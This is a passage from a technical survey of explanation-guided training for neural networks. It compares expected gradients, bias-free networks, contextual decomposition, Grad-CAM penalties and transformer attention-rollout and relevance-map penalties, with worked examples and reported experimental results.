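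The penalty can also be used to increase attributions. A network trained with a target of 1 for a list of toxic words clearly outperformed an ordinarily trained network when only 1% or 5% of the data was available. The advantage shrank with more data, as the ordinary network learned to use these words without the penalty.

All of this increased training time from 1 minute to 30 with 50 points on each line, and to 6 with 10 points. These times are for a simplified version in which the explanation loss does not update the word vectors directly, partly because the second derivatives would be slow to compute.

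Integrated gradients can also guide training without human targets. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* describes a method for small language models that trains a first model, computes its integrated gradients on the training data, and uses these scores to guide a second round of training. But the first model's biases can carry over. If that model relies on a shortcut, its scores will mark the shortcut as important.

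### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues reduce the cost and avoid a fixed baseline at the same time. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output over the training data. In the black-patch example, if half of the training images have the patch, its score is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5, so the penalty no longer misses it.

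An average can be estimated from samples, so each training step can use one random x′ and one random α per image. This takes one extra gradient, as does the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The other images in the batch can serve as baselines, which avoids loading more data. Each estimate is noisy, but Erion and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over many steps, as it does for the task loss.

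This is only partly true for a squared penalty. In the saturation example with baseline 0, a single sample is 2 if α is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The samples average 1, which is the correct score, but their squares average 2 instead of 1. On average, the squared penalty on single samples equals the squared penalty on the true score plus the variance of the samples. This penalty reaches zero only if the slope is zero almost everywhere on the sampled lines, which is stricter than requiring a score of zero.

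Erion and colleagues trained networks to produce attribution maps with certain general properties, without using annotation masks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they penalized differences between the attribution scores of neighbouring pixels. The resulting network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on very noisy images, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not make the network as robust. When they limited the loss of accuracy on clean images to one percentage point, both versions improved robustness only modestly.

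The difference was clearer in a task that used gene activity to predict how leukemia drugs act on a patient's cells. A penalty that pushed related genes toward similar scores improved predictions with expected gradients, but not significantly with plain gradients. The penalty also brought no benefit with a randomly rewired gene network, so the biological information mattered. These experiments suggest that the attribution method can affect the model's performance, but none of them tests a planted shortcut. The image experiments used one sample per step, and the gene experiment used ten.

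### Networks without bias terms

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, change the network so that a single gradient gives the exact integrated gradients. They remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums, and call the result an X-DNN. The argument has three steps:

1. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output of every layer by α, so F(αx) = αF(x). This holds for ReLU, average pooling and max pooling.
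2. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the slope at αx equals the slope at x. The slope is therefore constant along the line from a zero baseline to x.
3. The average slope is then the slope at x, and the integrated gradient is xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, or input times gradient.

The saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) needs two biases. A bias-free ReLU network with one input is a straight line on each side of zero, so it cannot flatten out between the baseline and the input.

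Removing the biases lowered accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. Hesse and colleagues measured how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. This share fell from 92.6% to 91.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 90.4% to 90.3% for a VGG-16. Input times gradient differed from integrated gradients by 93.8% on average in the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 0.0% in the bias-free version.

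They then repeated an experiment by Erion and colleagues, in which a model is trained on 100 patients to predict ten-year survival, with a penalty that encourages it to rely on few measurements. The bias-free network outperformed every other method that needs one gradient per step, including expected gradients with one sample. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match it and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 32 samples would make training about 130 times slower than with the bias-free network. One sample per step is workable, but not always as good as an accurate score.

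The method still has the blind spots of integrated gradients because it implicitly uses a zero baseline. A patch with the value zero still scores zero. The function min(x₁, x₂) can be written without biases as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and x₂ still scores zero at (1, 3). Rao and colleagues later included bias-free networks in their comparison on photographs of everyday objects.

### Contextual decomposition

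A mask can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) address this with contextual decomposition, which scores groups of pixels. The method splits each layer's output into a part β, which comes from the chosen group, and a remainder γ. It carries both parts forward through the network, and the final β is the group's score. Their explanation loss, CDEP, converts β into probabilities and takes the absolute difference from a target.

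A group's score includes interactions between its members, so it can differ from the sum of their individual scores. Suppose two pixels send signals of 2 and −1.5 to a ReLU unit, and the score β is the output that a group's signals would produce alone. Together, the pixels get a score of 0.5. Separately, the first would get 2 and the second 0.

In the Color MNIST data of Rieger and colleagues, each digit has its own colour during training, and the test images have inverted colours. CDEP penalizes the contributions of single, randomly chosen pixels, because one pixel is enough to show the colour, while the shape depends on several. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over thirty runs, and the time per pass over the Decoy MNIST training data.

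| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Color MNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Seconds per pass | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

On Decoy MNIST, the more elaborate methods had no advantage over the gradient penalty. On Color MNIST, only CDEP did better than random guessing, and its 31% accuracy is still poor for recognizing digits. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was so strong that the network always gave the same answer.

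Rieger and colleagues also tested CDEP on the skin-lesion photographs, where about half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones have the coloured patch. CDEP raised F1 on test images without patches from 0.56 to 0.61. A network that never saw the patch images in training reached 0.59. The gradient penalty lowered F1 to 0.46, but memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to run it with small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gradient penalty itself. The network trained with CDEP still used another shortcut, the rulers that doctors photograph more often next to cancerous lesions.

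The gains on text were larger. Rieger and colleagues inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. On reviews without these words, CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%.

Studies disagree about how much time and memory CDEP needs. It works during the forward pass and needs no second differentiation, and Rieger and colleagues describe it as often far faster than gradient-based methods. Their own timings on Decoy MNIST don't show this, and CDEP also used more memory there than the other two penalties. They did not test expected gradients on the skin lesions because they found the method too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues compared the two methods while training a whole VGG-16 on the same images and found that expected gradients was faster than CDEP and used less memory. They attribute CDEP's reported speed to the fact that Rieger and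 colleagues froze the early layers and could compute their outputs once in advance. CDEP also needs a separate forward pass for each group and its own rules for each type of layer. It is therefore most practical for scoring a few groups of pixels while training only the last layers.

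## Penalizing Grad-CAM and choosing the layer

Penalties on input gradients and integrated gradients use gradients of the output with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced to explain trained image networks, uses gradients with respect to the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each channel in that layer is a grid of activations that respond to one kind of pattern. Grad-CAM weights the channels by their influence on the output and adds them up.

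Let aₖᵢ be the activation of channel k in cell i, N the number of cells, and s the output to explain. The weight cₖ of a channel and the score Hᵢ of a cell are

cₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂s/∂aₖᵢ

Hᵢ = max(0, Σₖ cₖaₖᵢ)

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid and is followed by a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each channel and cell. The output is the sum of each activation times its weight, so the gradient with respect to each activation is its weight.

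| Cell | Activation, channel 1 | Activation, channel 2 | Gradient, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (bird) | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Top right (bird) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

1. Average the gradients of each channel. This gives a weight of 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels. The four cells get 3, 1, 2 and −4.
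3. Apply the ReLU, which turns the −4 into 0. The map is 3, 1, 2 and 0.

A loss that squares every score outside the mask gives 2² + 0² = 4 for this map, all of it from the bottom-left cell.

### What the average and the ReLU hide

The penalty in this example falls on the wrong cell. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives each cell's contribution to the output: 6, 1, 0 and 8. The bottom-right cell contributes 8 of the 15 points but is not penalized, while the bottom-left cell contributes nothing.

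In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace this error to the averaging step. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average and uses the cell-by-cell products. They prove that it shows the true contributions at the last convolutional layer if a single fully connected layer follows.

The two methods agree at the last convolutional layer of networks that average each channel over all cells before the final layer, as ResNet and DenseNet do. All gradients within a channel are equal there, so averaging them loses nothing. At earlier layers, the gradients differ from cell to cell, so averaging them discards information.

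The ReLU causes a different problem, which also affects networks with average pooling. Suppose the same activations feed such a network, with class weights of 4 and −4. The gradients are 1 everywhere in channel 1 and −1 everywhere in channel 2, so the map is the same as before. This time the values before the ReLU are the true contributions, and they add up to an output of 2. The bottom-right cell lowers the output by 4, perhaps because it shows water and the output is the landbird score. The network depends on this cell, but the ReLU sets its score to zero. The slope of the ReLU is also zero there, so the penalty can't reduce the dependence.

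The ReLU helps a person looking at a heat map because it leaves only the regions that favour the class. A penalty on the values before the ReLU would also include evidence against the class.

### What training on Grad-CAM costs

Grad-CAM requires only the gradient from the output back to the guidance layer. At the last convolutional layer of a network with average pooling, this gradient is the final linear layer's weights divided by the number of cells. The map is then a weighted sum of activations, so there is no need to differentiate through the network a second time. The explanation loss can be backpropagated through the earlier layers together with the task loss.

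The actual savings depend on the code. Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) write in *Batch-CAM* that their earlier version processed one image at a time and stored intermediate results from the full backward pass. Their new version computes the derivative with respect to the activations directly, for a whole batch at once.

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradients for a batch by summing its images' outputs and differentiating the sum. Each image still receives its own gradient because one image's output doesn't depend on another's activations. A batch of 32 images therefore needs one extra backward pass instead of 32. This independence fails if there is a batch-normalization layer between the guidance layer and the output, because batch normalization uses averages over the batch during training.

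On a ResNet-18, Hundal and colleagues' method lengthened training by 0.2% to 5%, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that the input-gradient penalty made training the same type of network about three times slower. For five other architectures, however, the Grad-CAM overhead was 30% to 73%. This is more than the last layer alone should add, so the extra backward pass may have run through the whole network.

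### The gradient penalty at the last layer

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) moves the loss of Ross and colleagues from the input to the last convolutional layer. Later papers treat this as the Grad-CAM version of that loss. The published formula still squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities, with an added weight for each class, but takes that gradient with respect to the layer's activations.

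The formula penalizes the gradients without multiplying them by the activations, so it isn't quite a penalty on the Grad-CAM map. The difference matters in a network with average pooling and one final layer, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. There, penalizing the background cells can only shrink the channel's weight for the whole image. VGG-16, which Schramowski and colleagues used for colour images, has fully connected layers that treat the cells separately, so the gradient can vary between them.

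They tested the loss on 2,410 images of leaf discs from sugar beet plants, some healthy and some infected with a fungus. The discs lay on a nutrient gel that looked different in the two groups. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths besides visible light, reached 99% accuracy but relied largely on the gel. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so only the leaf was marked as allowed in the masks.

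With the penalty, accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. There were no test images without the shortcut, so Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background with average values. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the two classes' accuracies, over five runs.

| Background in the test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
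| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

An accuracy of 50% is chance level, so the ordinary network's performance depended heavily on the background. The penalized network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. Some of this loss may come from the unnatural look of the edited images.

The same penalty was less successful on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried guidance weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never ignored the background completely. They point out that the hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, so it had a better alternative to the gel. They also chose the guidance weight by looking at the resulting maps. This avoids relying on biased validation data, but it selects for plausible maps rather than directly for a change in behaviour.

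Schramowski and colleagues prefer to penalize wrong reasons when experts can't say what a correct map should look like. HINT, a related method, instead rewards the network for using regions that people have marked.

### Receptive fields and the guidance layer

A late-layer map has another weakness, which remains even if it shows each cell's contribution exactly. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can influence its activation, and it is much larger than the cell's own position suggests. Each 3×3 convolution widens the field by two cells of the grid below, and each pooling step makes the cells twice as wide. In VGG-16, the field grows as follows:

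| Block | Convolutions | Pixels per cell | Receptive field at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1×1 | 5×5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2×2 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 3 | 4×4 | 40×40 |
| 4 | 3 | 8×8 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 3 | 16×16 | 196×196 |

A cell in the last layer therefore represents 16×16 pixels in the map but can respond to an area 150 times as large. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is wider than a 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence, but a cell on the bird can still carry information about the water.

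*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same gradual growth, from local information in the first layers to the entire image. In *HM* (2022), which outlines objects after seeing only a few examples, some information about the object also spreads to cells outside it. Removing those cells therefore discards useful detail, especially in deeper layers.

A single convolutional unit can produce a perfect map while depending completely on the background. One such unit computes max(0, b + w − 1) in every cell, where b is 1 in cells that show the bird and 0 elsewhere, and w is the amount of water in the neighbouring cells, from 0 to 1.

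- In a bird cell surrounded by water, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- In a bird cell surrounded by land, it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- In a background cell, b is 0, so the result is 0 whatever w is.

If the waterbird score is the average of this unit over the image, the Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere outside the bird, so the explanation loss is zero for any guidance weight. But the score of a waterbird drops to zero when the bird stands on land. An input-gradient penalty on the water pixels would detect the dependence on water in this case, because the score changes with w.

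An experiment by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* indicates how much background information late cells can carry. They trained networks to identify 200 bird species and tested them on Waterbirds images, which show the same species in front of new backgrounds. They set the background cells to zero in both training and testing, which is stricter than any penalty on those cells. The table gives accuracy in percent for three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, depending on where they removed the background.

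| Network | After the last stage | After the second-to-last stage | In the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.2 | 81.2 | 88.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.4 | 79.7 | 88.2 |

Without masking, ConvNeXt-B reached 76.2% accuracy. Removing the background from the image raised accuracy by 10.8 points, but removing it after the last stage added only 2.2. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that smaller receptive fields explain the advantage of earlier masking.

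When they trained only the final classification layer of ConvNeXt-B, late masking raised accuracy from 66.0% to 78.0%, close to the 80.1% from masking the image. This may be because the frozen layers kept bird and background information mostly separate, while training the whole network let background information move into the bird cells. The evidence for this is indirect, since full training also improved the network without masks.

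Explanation-guided training needs no masks at test time, so these numbers don't predict how well it will work. When only the final layer was trained, training on masked images and testing on unmasked ones gave 67.2% accuracy, barely above the 66.0% from ordinary training.

An earlier guidance layer has smaller receptive fields as well as a finer grid. But training on it takes longer, because computing the update requires differentiating through more layers. Grad-CAM's average over cells is also less accurate there. Schramowski et al. and Hundal et al. chose the last convolutional layer because it combines high-level features with some information about position.

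### Which output to differentiate

Grad-CAM explains one number, chosen from the several that a classifier computes. The classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

This creates a loophole in a penalty on the true class's logit. Suppose a network computes the waterbird logit as bird evidence plus water evidence and keeps the landbird logit at zero. Subtracting the water evidence from both logits leaves their difference unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. But the waterbird logit now contains only bird evidence, so its map no longer shows the water. Training can therefore reduce the explanation loss to zero without changing the network's predictions. A map of the difference between the logits closes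 this loophole because it still shows the water.

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) compared seven choices of the output that Grad-CAM differentiates. They call these loss formulations, but only the output changes, and the explanation loss is the same in all seven. One output is the disease-class logit alone. The other six are the difference between the two classes' logits or probabilities, used directly, as an absolute value, or squared.

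They trained 224 DenseNet-121 networks, one for each combination of seven diseases, four guidance weights and eight variants, including ordinary training. The data came from VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. The explanation loss is the share of the strongest half of the map that lies outside the boxes. It applies only to images with the disease, so if a shortcut marks healthy patients, the loss would not penalize it on their images.

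Faruqui and Dubey measured the maps in three ways. Coverage is the share of boxes in which at least 1% of the area belongs to the strongest half of the map. Top precision is the share of that half lying inside the boxes, and overall precision is the share of the map's total score inside them.

- Accuracy was similar for most outputs. Its median stayed stable as the guidance weight rose from 0.25 to 1, but its mean fell slightly and the results varied more.
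- Ordinary training gave high coverage but low precision, because its maps were spread over most of the image.
- The disease logit alone did poorly on all three map measures. Logit differences gave higher precision than probability differences, and the squared logit difference gave the most consistent results.
- With a higher guidance weight, overall precision rose while coverage and top precision fell.

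Faruqui and Dubey explain the advantage of logits by the small gradients of probabilities near 0 and 1. The mathematics makes this explanation doubtful. All six difference outputs are functions of the logit difference d, so each map before the ReLU is the map of d multiplied by a factor:

| Output | Factor at d = 2 | Factor at d = 5 | Factor at d = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
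| Absolute logit difference | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Squared logit difference | 4 | 10 | −4 |
| Probability difference | 0.21 | 0.013 | 0.21 |
| Absolute probability difference | 0.21 | 0.013 | −0.21 |
| Squared probability difference | 0.32 | 0.026 | −0.32 |

Faruqui and Dubey rescale every map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing the loss, which cancels any positive factor. So all six outputs should give the same map and the same update for a correctly classified disease image. The outputs differ only when the network misclassifies the image (d below zero). The absolute and squared versions then reverse the map, so it highlights evidence for the healthy class.

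The plain logit difference and the plain probability difference should train identically, apart from numerical effects such as a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each combination has only one network, so random variation between training runs could also explain part of the reported gap.

The published loss sets the strongest half of the map to 1 and the rest to 0. A small change in the parameters usually leaves this binary map unchanged, in which case the loss has zero gradient and gradient descent can't use it to update the parameters. The maps did change with the guidance weight, so the code presumably uses a smoother version. All three measures concern plausibility, and the experiment includes no shifted test set.

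### Using the maps of both classes

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, start from evidence that a true-class map can mislead. They trained networks whose true-class maps pointed to the edges of the image, without harming performance. In their examples, subtracting the false-class map often made the actual subject visible again, such as the chest in an X-ray or the area around the eyes in a face.

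They then compared four explanation losses on DenseNet-121 networks. They use class activation maps, which equal Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU, up to a constant factor, at the last layer of this architecture. Each loss takes the mean squared difference between a rescaled map and a target:

- The baseline matches the true-class map to a human map of important regions.
- Difference training matches the true-class map minus the false-class map to the human map.
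- Per-class training matches the true-class map to the human map and the false-class map to its inverse.
- Contrast training matches the true-class map to the human map and the false-class map to the inverse of the true-class map.

The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance level) with the standard deviation across runs. The iris task is to detect fake or altered eyes when one type of attack is missing from training. The face task is to detect synthetic faces, mostly from image generators absent from the training data.

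| Training | Chest X-rays | Iris attacks | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.602 ± 0.029 |
| Difference | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
| Per-class | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.651 ± 0.023 |
| Contrast | 0.855 ± 0.002 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

The new losses did slightly worse on X-rays, where training and test images come from the same source. Difference training improved the detection of synthetic faces by about 5 points, but not for all generators. AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.804 for StyleGAN2 but fell from 0.376 to 0.348 for StarGAN. Contrast training was ahead for all seven types of iris attack, but by at most 0.006, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

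The loss in per-class training is lowest when the background provides evidence for the wrong class, so it rewards dependence on the background instead of removing it. Per-class and contrast training also give their two map terms a combined weight twice that of the task loss, while the baseline and difference training weight the map and task losses equally. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the choice of class from the effect of the strength of the guidance.

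### Grad-CAM with segmentation masks

Hundal and colleagues compute the Grad-CAM map from the logit of the true class and compare it with an exact outline of the object. Their loss is the average map score outside the outline minus the average score inside it. In the 2×2 example, dividing the map by its maximum gives 1, 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The average is 0.67 on the bird and 0.33 on the background, so the loss is −0.33. Training can lower the loss by reducing the scores on the background or by raising those on the bird.

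The experiments tested the method, CAMAL, on breast ultrasound images, 37 breeds of pets and 102 kinds of flowers, with six architectures and ten training runs for each combination. They compared it with ordinary training and with training guided by masks from CLIP. Overlap is the area shared by the strongest part of the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The table gives the results for pets in percent.

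| Network | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, CLIP masks | Overlap, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CLIP masks | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| SwinV2-T | 8.9 | 5.1 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
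| MaxViT-T | 7.5 | 4.8 | 73.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across the three datasets, CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of 18 cases, by about 3 points on average. Some of the largest gains came in settings where ordinary training did poorly, such as ConvNeXt-T on ultrasound images, where accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.8%.

Improvement in overlap poorly predicts improvement in accuracy. CAMAL's maps overlapped far more with the objects than those from CLIP guidance, but CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the cases. For MaxViT-T on pets, overlap was 74.0% with CAMAL and 4.8% with CLIP masks, while accuracy was 94.1% and 94.3%, respectively.

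Hundal and colleagues also blacked out pixels in order of their map scores and recorded the network's confidence. The area under the resulting curve was 13.6% lower for CAMAL than for ordinary training, so confidence fell faster, which suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered more to the prediction. However, CAMAL's maps rank the whole object highest, and blacking out the object would reduce the confidence of most classifiers, including one that also uses the background.

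The method can also work without class labels. In four scenarios based on the video game Doom, Hundal and colleagues differentiated the network's estimate of its future reward instead of a class logit. The maps matched the relevant objects better, but the increase in average reward was not statistically significant.

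## Penalizing attention and relevance maps in transformers

Experiments by Hundal and colleagues show that Grad-CAM also works on vision transformers. Attribution maps for transformers can also come from their attention weights, which control how information moves between parts of the image.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a token, which is a vector of numbers. With patches of 16×16 pixels, an image of 224×224 pixels gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 tokens. A standard vision transformer also adds a CLS token, which belongs to no patch and whose final vector goes to the classifier. In each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value vector. The attention weights come from comparing the queries Q with the keys K, whose vectors have length d:

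W = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Row i of W contains token i's attention weights over all tokens, which add up to 1. A skip connection adds the average of the value vectors, weighted by this row, to token i's old vector. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Each layer has several heads, which compute these averages in parallel with different weights.

The simplest attribution map is the CLS token's row of the last layer's attention matrix. However, earlier layers have already mixed information between the patch tokens, so the token at the bird's position may also contain information about the water.

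### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. An example with one bird patch, one water patch and two layers shows how it works. The table lists the attention weights that matter for the CLS token, with very small weights rounded to 0.

| Reading token | To CLS | To bird | To water |
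|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS, head 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Layer 1, CLS, head 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, bird, both heads | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, CLS, both heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

1. Average the heads. The CLS row in layer 1 becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).
2. Mix each row half-and-half with the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. In layer 1, the CLS row becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the bird row (0, 0.7, 0.3). In layer 2, the CLS row becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0).
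3. Multiply the layers. The final CLS row is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.4 × (0, 0.7, 0.3) = (0.36, 0.40, 0.24).

Rollout gives the water a score of 0.24, while the last layer's attention alone would give it 0. Half of the score comes from the CLS token's attention to the water in layer 1, and half from the bird token's attention to it in the same layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a placeholder and measured the change in the predicted probability. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model for film reviews, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They recommend rollout as a diagnostic tool but warn that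 it rests on many simplifying assumptions.

### What rollout leaves out

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout omits the value vectors, the projection that follows them, the normalization layers and the MLPs. They conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads through the network but is not a faithful attribution of the whole model.

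Because attention weights leave out the value vectors, training could lower a penalty on the weights without changing what tokens contribute to each other. A token's contribution to another token is the attention weight it receives times its value vector. Suppose the bird token attends to the water token with a weight of 0.3. Training could reduce this weight to 0.03 and make the water token's value vector ten times as long. The contribution would stay the same, but a squared penalty on the weight would fall by a factor of 100.

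Rollout also doesn't depend on the class. It produces the same map for an image whether we ask why the model predicted a waterbird or why it didn't predict a landbird. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, consider such a map still informative when each image shows a single labelled object. But a penalty on the map can only discourage all attention to a region. It treats water the same way whether the water supports the waterbird class, counts against the landbird class, or doesn't affect the prediction. The penalty also has no effect on the final classification layer, because rollout doesn't depend on that layer's weights.

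One advantage of this independence from the class scores is that the rollout map doesn't change when the same water-dependent amount is subtracted from every logit. That subtraction can hide the water evidence from a single-logit Grad-CAM map.

In deep networks, the CLS row of the rollout matrix may also become less specific to the CLS token. Biccari and colleagues show that when the matrix's rows move close together, they all approach one common profile. The CLS row then mainly shows which tokens receive attention overall. The rows moved closer together with depth in their own transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements and average all final token vectors instead of using a CLS token.

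How faithful rollout appears depends on the test. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied the same kind of pixel-removal test as Hundal and colleagues to images of semiconductor wafers. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.211 for a small vision transformer with rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525 for three other networks with Grad-CAM. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the networks reversed. The comparison also changed the network along with the attribution method, so it can't be used to rank the methods alone.

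### Weighting attention by class gradients

The relevance maps of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the class into the calculation. For each head, the method multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the class logit s with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

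Ā = mean over heads of max(0, W · ∂s/∂W)

The full map R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR. The CLS row of the final R gives the patch scores.

The derivative ∂s/∂W contains much of what rollout omits. For the attention weight from token i to token j, it equals the value vector of token j multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to the head's output at token i. That slope depends on the later layers and on the class. This closes the value-vector loophole, because if the weight shrinks by a factor of ten and the value vector grows by the same factor, their product doesn't change. A head with no influence on the logit has a derivative of zero, whereas rollout counts every head equally.

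In the example, we treat the averaged weights as a single head. We assume that in both layers the waterbird logit rises by 1 per unit of attention to the bird and by 0.5 per unit of attention to the water, and that attention to the CLS token has no effect.

1. In layer 1, the products are (0, 0.4, 0.2) in the CLS row and (0, 0.4, 0.3) in the bird row.
2. Adding the identity gives (1, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 1.4, 0.3).
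3. In layer 2, the only product in the CLS row is 0.8, for the bird. The final CLS row is (1, 0.4, 0.2) + 0.8 × (0, 1.4, 0.3) = (1, 1.52, 0.44).

If attention to the water instead lowers the landbird logit by 0.5 per unit and everything else stays the same, the landbird map is (1, 1.52, 0). The water's score of 0, compared with 0.44 for the other class, is misleading because the water does affect the landbird logit. As with the ReLU in Grad-CAM, a penalty on the landbird map would miss this dependence. Because the map depends on only one logit, the loophole of shifting evidence equally out of all logits is also open again.

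Training on relevance maps also takes more computation than training on rollout. Rollout uses only the forward pass, while the update for a relevance map requires differentiating the gradients in ∂s/∂W a second time.

### Fine-tuning on relevance maps in 2022

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, used these maps to correct models that had already finished ordinary training on ImageNet. They had noticed that the maps often highlighted the background, or only a few small spots on the object. Their objective has three terms:

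- The background loss is the mean squared score outside the object, so it pushes these scores toward 0.
- The foreground loss is the mean squared distance between the scores on the object and 1.
- The stability term is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class that the model itself ranks first.

Within the explanation loss, the background term has a weight of 2 and the foreground term only 0.3. Chefer and colleagues chose these weights because they considered reliance on the background the more common fault and wanted the model to be free to focus on particular parts of the object. The explanation loss as a whole has a weight of 0.8, and the stability term has a weight of 0.2.

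The fine-tuning used 1,500 training images with masks, covering 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with three images each, and ran for 50 passes over them. The masks came either from human annotators or from TokenCut, a method that finds the main object without labels. Chefer and colleagues used the same loss weights for all seven vision transformers. They chose each model's learning rate using ordinary ImageNet images, so they did no tuning on the shifted test sets.

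The table shows accuracy in percent with human masks. ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer. The last column gives the average change across all seven models, in percentage points.

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 81.5 | 80.3 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-v2 (new images of the same kind) | 71.1 | 70.0 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 16.0 | 24.1 | +5.8 |
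| ObjectNet (controlled backgrounds and viewpoints) | 35.1 | 42.2 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) | 33.8 | 36.3 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 36.2 | +0.9 |
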